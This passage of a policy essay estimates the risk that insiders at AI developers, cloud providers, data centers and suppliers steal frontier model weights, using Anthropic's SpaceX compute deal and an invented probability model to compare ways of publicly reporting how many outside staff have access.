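SpaceX has both motives in an extreme form. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. SpaceX had merged earlier that year with xAI, which makes the Grok models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil" a few months before the deal, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's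 inefficient mixed-architecture design*, so a competitor's building presumably has decrypted copies of Claude in memory.

凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX also covers Colossus 2. Musk has said SpaceX trains Grok there. If Anthropic uses that site too, Claude's weights could be in the same complex as the machines that train a rival model.

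SpaceX, on the other hand, has rent to lose. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract could be worth up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can end it with three months' notice. Losing two years of rent at the current rate would cost SpaceX $30 billion.

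The risk of losing rent is a strong reason for SpaceX's executives not to order a theft, and a good reason to think Habryka's 6% is too high for a provider in SpaceX's position. It affects individual workers much less, because a technician who sold the weights wouldn't lose any rent. The rent gives SpaceX a reason to watch its technicians carefully, but also a reason not to tell Anthropic if one of them stole the weights.

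### One developer in numbers

Suppose a developer has 75 employees who can reach its weights, and outside companies have 400 cloud engineers, 2,500 technicians and 200 supplier staff whose work gives them some chance of taking the weights. A count of employees would leave out those 3,100 people.

Let N be the number of people in a group, p the chance that any one of them turns thief in a given year, and s the chance that a thief succeeds. The chance that a particular person steals the weights is p × s, so the chance that they don't is 1 − p·s. Multiplying that figure across everyone gives the chance that nobody steals them, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the overall risk:

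risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p·s)^N

The symbol ∏ means that the results for the four groups are multiplied together. In this example, p is 0.001 for everyone, or one person in a thousand each year. This figure and the values of s below are invented.

| Kind of worker | N | s | Share of people | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 75 | 0.5 | 2% | 60% |
| Cloud engineers | 400 | 0.02 | 13% | 13% |
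| Technicians | 2,500 | 0.005 | 79% | 20% |
| Supplier staff | 200 | 0.02 | 6% | 6% |

For employees, 1 − p·s is 0.9995, and raising it to the power of 75 gives about 0.963. The other groups give 0.992, 0.988 and 0.996. The four figures multiply to 0.940, so the risk of a theft within the year is about 6.0%.

Counting only employees would put the risk at 3.7%, so the third step of the argument holds for this developer. However, outside staff make up 98% of the people but only about 40% of the risk. Taking access away from 25 employees would reduce the risk as much as taking it away from all 2,500 technicians.

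That result depends on the technicians' low chance of success. If s for technicians were 0.05 instead of 0.005, the total risk would be about 16%, and technicians would account for more than 70% of it. Someone could cause that increase by publishing a cheap, reliable way to read weights from an open server, even if staffing stayed the same. Doubling the number of technicians to 5,000 while keeping s at 0.005 would raise the risk only to 7.2%.

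Experience provides a limited check on p. With 3,175 people and p at 0.001, about three would attempt a theft each year, and nearly all would fail. If the companies involved have good detection and have seen no attempts for several years, p is probably too high. If their detection is poor, seeing no attempts is only weak evidence about p.

Using the same p for everyone is also unrealistic. Employers screen their staff differently, and p should include the chance that someone else takes over a person's account. A commenter under Habryka's post noted that criminal groups typically hack an insider and use that person's access. This raises p more for employees and cloud engineers, who log in remotely, than for technicians, who have to be in the building.

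### When people don't act independently

The formula assumes that each person's decision and chance of success are independent of everyone else's. This assumption fails in at least three ways, and each affects the risk differently.

The formula underestimates the risk because it leaves out accomplices. With p at 0.001, there is about a 30% chance that at least one cloud engineer and at least one technician decide to steal the weights in the same year. Most such pairs would never find each other, but a foreign intelligence service could recruit both. If 5% of these pairs met and succeeded, the total risk would rise from 6.0% to about 7.4%. That increase is larger than the 1.2% risk from all the technicians acting alone.

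An executive's order creates a risk that hardly depends on the number of workers. If Habryka's 6% is right and half of such attempts succeed, the order adds a 3% risk, and the total becomes about 8.8%. (His figure matches the developer's 6.0% by coincidence.) Halving the number of engineers wouldn't change the 3%, because the executive would need only a few of them.

A shared flaw in the hardware changes everyone's chance of success, s, at once. Suppose technicians normally have no chance, but in one year out of ten a flaw raises their s to 0.05. Their average s is still 0.005, and the average yearly risk is still about 6%. But the developer would face a risk of 4.8% in nine years out of ten and 16% in the other, and its staff count would be the same every year.

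### Objections to publishing a number

Someone could accept all three steps and still think that a developer shouldn't publish a count of outside staff.

Rough counts of technicians may be good enough, even though nobody outside the provider can fully check them. If the true number in the example were 1,500 or 3,500 instead of 2,500, the risk would be 5.5% or 6.5%. An error in s would distort the estimate far more, and an auditor can't find it by counting people. The difficulty of checking the counts is therefore a better reason to spend the auditor's time on technical controls than to leave technicians out.

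Publishing small, specific counts could also help attackers. If a developer reported that five people at one named company control the decryption key, an attacker would know where to start recruiting. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "about 2,500 technicians at several companies", since anyone can guess that data centers employ technicians. A developer could publish ranges, combine figures from several providers, and give the exact numbers only to people who need them.

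Anthropic already has a procedure that could be used to check a count of outside staff without publishing it. Its July 2026 policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions would stop a reader from judging the risk. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and Anthropic says it wouldn't withhold something merely because it was sensitive. The reviewer then publishes an opinion, including on whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing confidential details. The reviewer could say that Anthropic has a credible count of outside staff and that the number doesn't change the risk assessment. A strict confidentiality clause in a cloud contract might still prevent this.

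A developer that built its own data centers would also look worse, because hiring the technicians would raise its count without raising the risk. This is a serious problem for a count limited to employees, but it mostly goes away if the developer counts people by what they do, regardless of who employs them.

### Four ways to report the same developer

The invented developer uses two cloud companies, a data-center landlord and three hardware makers. It could report its 3,175 people in four ways. The table shows what it would publish today and after each of three separate changes. In the first, it hires 300 of the technicians from one of its cloud companies to do the same work. In the second, it removes 25 employees' access. In the third, someone publishes the attack that raises s for technicians to 0.05.

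| Format | Today (risk 6.0%) | Hires 300 technicians (still 6.0%) | Removes 25 employees' access (4.8%) | New attack (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 75 | 375 | 50 | 75 |
| One grand total | 3,175 | 3,175 | 3,150 | 3,175 |
| Separate counts: employees, engineers, technicians, suppliers | 75, 400, 2,500, 200 | Unchanged | 50, 400, 2,500, 200 | Unchanged |
| Employee count, list of companies, and evidence for leaving out their staff | 75 and six companies | 375 and six companies | 50 and six companies | 75 and six companies, with the evidence on technicians out of date |

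An auditor can easily check a count of employees only by comparing the developer's access system with its personnel records. The count is accurate if it is labeled "employees". In the example, employees account for most of the risk until the new attack appears, and only about a fifth of it afterward. The developer could also easily lower the count without making its weights any safer, by moving 20 of the 75 people to a contractor and reporting 55.

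**One grand total** is the most complete of the four options and probably the least informative. The total is 42 times the employee count, but the risk is only 1.6 times as high. Taking access away from 25 employees cuts the risk by a fifth but the total by less than 1%. A developer could lower the total much more, to 1,075, without anyone losing access, by redefining "technician" to include only the 400 who had opened one of its servers that month. An auditor would need records from every company involved to confirm either figure.

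**Separate counts**, with one row for each kind of worker, let readers see where the people are and apply their own estimates of p and s. When the new attack appears, the numbers don't change, but anyone who reads about the attack can see that 2,500 people could use it. An auditor can check the employee row closely and compare the technician row with badge records, but would struggle with the supplier row, because a chip maker may refuse to provide a staff list. The developer can still shrink a row by changing its published definition, but readers could notice the change. Adding what each group would need to succeed, such as "with help from a host engineer", would deal with part of the accomplice problem.

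A developer could publish an employee count, a list of companies and the evidence for excluding their staff. Outsiders can check much of the list against reported deals. For Anthropic, The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* names Amazon, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia, Fluidstack and SpaceX, so a reader would notice if Anthropic left SpaceX off the list. The list would also show that a direct competitor hosts the weights, which no headcount shows. Smaller firms, such as landlords, repair contractors and makers of network cards, would be easier to leave out unnoticed.

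The evidence is the useful part of this format and the easiest to fake, since a developer could write "our partners maintain strong controls" next to every name. Each entry should therefore state who tested the controls, when, and what the test left out. An entry for Amazon could cite NCC Group's 2023 review of the Nitro design as a reason to leave out engineers who operate the hosts. The review excluded physical security, so it would not justify leaving out technicians. Anthropic would have to find other evidence for them or say how many there are.

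This is also the only format in which the new attack requires a change to the published information, because the developer's reason for excluding technicians no longer holds. The format has the same weakness as the employee count when the developer hires technicians, but the developer could fix that by reporting them on a separate line.

For the public, the company list with evidence seems the best of the four, provided the developer splits its own employees by job. The separate counts would be more useful to an auditor or outside reviewer, who could see the exact numbers and ask how the provider arrived at them. The two require most of the same information, so preparing both wouldn't take the developer much more work.
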